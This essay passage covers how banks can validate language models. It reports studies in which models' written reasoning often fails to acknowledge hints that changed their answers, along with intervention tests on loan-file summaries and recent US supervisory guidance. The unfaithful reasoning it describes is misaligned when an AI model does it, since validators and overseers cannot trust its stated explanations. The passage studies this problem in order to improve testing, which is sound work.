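*Mirage* gives a reason to doubt that the criterion can be applied to large language models. When Asadi and colleagues asked models about images without supplying them, the models described visual details with no sign of uncertainty more than 60% of the time on average. The models' written reasoning looked no different from reasoning about a real image, so a validator reading it would have concluded that the model was using an image.

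Researchers can test a model's stated reasoning by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the model's answer, they can check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. This is an intervention test in which the hint is a planted spurious feature.

Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint in a 2025 study. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation was not a sign of faithfulness.

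Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints included a user's opinion, a visual pattern among the answers, and information that the model should not have had. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs with a hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

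These rates greatly affect how much a validator can learn from a model's explanations. Suppose a model relies on an improper cue in 100 of 1,000 answers and never mentions a cue it didn't use. If it acknowledges the cue in 40 of those 100 answers, the other 60 are among the 960 answers whose explanations mention no improper cue. An answer with such an explanation therefore has about a 6% chance of relying on an improper cue, compared with 10% for all answers. If the model acknowledges the cue 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. But a validator doesn't know how often a model acknowledges cues that nobody deliberately planted.

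How often models acknowledge a cue also depends on its type. Models in Young's study acknowledged hints based on a user's opinion 53.9% of the time, but consistency hints only 35.5%. Young also cites a finding that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A bank reading a model's stated reasoning might therefore learn about cues that mislead the model but find almost no mention of a spurious feature that usually gives the right answer.

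Acknowledgement is hard to measure. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart, and for hints about a user's opinion, two of the methods agreed little more often than they would by chance. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. These figures are rough because a model can mention a hint without acknowledging its influence. Still, a validator who reads only the final answer is likely to miss many acknowledgements.

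Stated reasoning is useful for identifying inappropriate features that a model may rely on. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention influential cues significantly more often than other models do. If a model's stated reasoning includes marking down an applicant because of her neighbourhood, the bank should investigate, but it should test for the influence of neighbourhoods even when the reasoning doesn't mention them.

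Researchers can also examine the values a model computes internally, which Young suggests may reveal influences missing from the written reasoning. But an active feature doesn't necessarily affect the output, so a validator would have to change the feature inside the model and see whether the answer changed. Banks that use a model through its provider's interface usually can't do this.

### Testing summaries of loan files

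A bank can run intervention tests on its own use of a language model without access to the model's internals. Suppose it collects 200 loan files that each record a missed payment. It makes a second version of each file, deleting that record and any other traces of the missed payment, such as a late fee. It also makes a control version that keeps the missed payment but omits an unrelated entry of similar length.

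| Version of the file | Summaries that mention a missed payment |
|---|---:|
| Original | 190 of 200 |
| Missed payment deleted | 14 of 200 |
| Unrelated entry deleted | 184 of 200 |

The summaries omit the missed payment in 93% of the files where the bank deleted it and 8% of the control files, so the evidence gap is 0.85. This is good by the standard of the medical tests, but it may not be good enough for a bank. In 14 files, the summary included a missed payment that was no longer in the file, which could lead the bank to deny a borrower a loan. In ten of the original files, the summary left out a real missed payment, which could cost the bank money.

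The bank should also test whether the model reports what loan files usually contain instead of what a particular file contains. If 98% of files include two years of tax returns, a model that always reports them as present will be right 98% of the time. Testing it on files without the returns would show this failure. The bank probably has some of these files already, and they are preferable to files edited to remove the returns, because MedScope-4B's improvement carried over poorly to unedited pictures.

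Other tests could change the borrower's name or rearrange the documents. Neither change should affect the facts in the summary, but either could shift its emphasis, which is harder to detect. A summary that opens with a borrower's debts creates a different impression from one that opens with her income, even if both contain the same numbers. The bank could ask loan officers to compare the two versions without telling them which name was on each file.

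Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so the bank needs to run each version several times. If two summaries of the same file disagree about a missed payment 4% of the time, a 5% disagreement rate after changing the name is little evidence that the model responds to names.

The sample has to be large enough to detect rare errors. If none of the summaries of 200 independent files contains an invented missed payment, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A bank that summarises 50,000 files a year might then have up to about 750 such errors.

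Asking the model to cite a page for each statement makes errors easier to find, because a loan officer can check the page. A correct citation shows that the file supports the statement, but not that the model used that page. The model may have written "two years of tax returns provided" from a learned pattern and then found a page to match. The summary would still be correct, but the same pattern will cause an error when the returns are missing.

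Like other intervention tests, these cover only the facts and cues somebody thought to change. Their results apply only to the model version and instructions that the bank tested, so the bank should run the tests again if the provider updates the model or the bank rewrites its instructions.

### Supervision since April 2026

US supervisors have not required tests like these. SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI. A summariser might fall outside it anyway, because the Federal Reserve and the other agencies define a model as something that produces "quantitative estimates". The agencies leave banks to choose suitable controls for excluded systems through their own risk management.

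The consultancy Protiviti (2026) reports that the agencies have committed to issuing a request for information on AI models, which would let banks and others comment before any new guidance. An opinion article in American Banker argues that the old framework fit language models poorly, but that removing it without a replacement creates risk.

One agency has since addressed part of that gap. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54, introduced a framework for the agency's examiners. The name is misleading because the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" to cover everything that US law calls artificial intelligence, which would include a simple program that detects card fraud, along with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The OCC cites a recent executive order for this usage.

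James M. Gallagher, the OCC's chief national bank examiner, signed the bulletin, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. The framework sets no expectations for banks, and they do not have to use it to assess their own systems. Banks will probably still read it closely, since it lists what an examiner may ask about.

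One of the framework's sixteen components extends model risk management to these systems. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says some existing principles "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring the systems. According to the summary, banks may also adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work to the possible consequences, how fast the system changes, whether its outputs vary between runs, and how much it relies on outside or continuously updated models.

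Both points are sensible for a language model, and they give a bank good reason to repeat its tests after an update. But neither addresses which inputs a model should depend on, or what evidence would show that it does. A bank could follow both without ever testing whether deleting a missed payment from a loan file changes the model's output.

Under other, more specific components, a bank may document what a system is for, what it is not for and which data it can use. This would give a validator the defined task that a general-purpose model lacks. The OCC also suggests classifying a system by the harm it could do and its freedom to act, regardless of its technical sophistication. In its example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

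Whether a loan summariser counts as a low-risk drafting aid under this scheme depends on how loan officers use it. One possible control in the framework is human review of an output before anyone acts on it. Officers can't notice a missing debt or an invented late payment from the summary alone, but if they read the whole file each time, they gain little from the summary. A bank that relies on this control could test it by giving officers some summaries with known errors and counting how many they catch.
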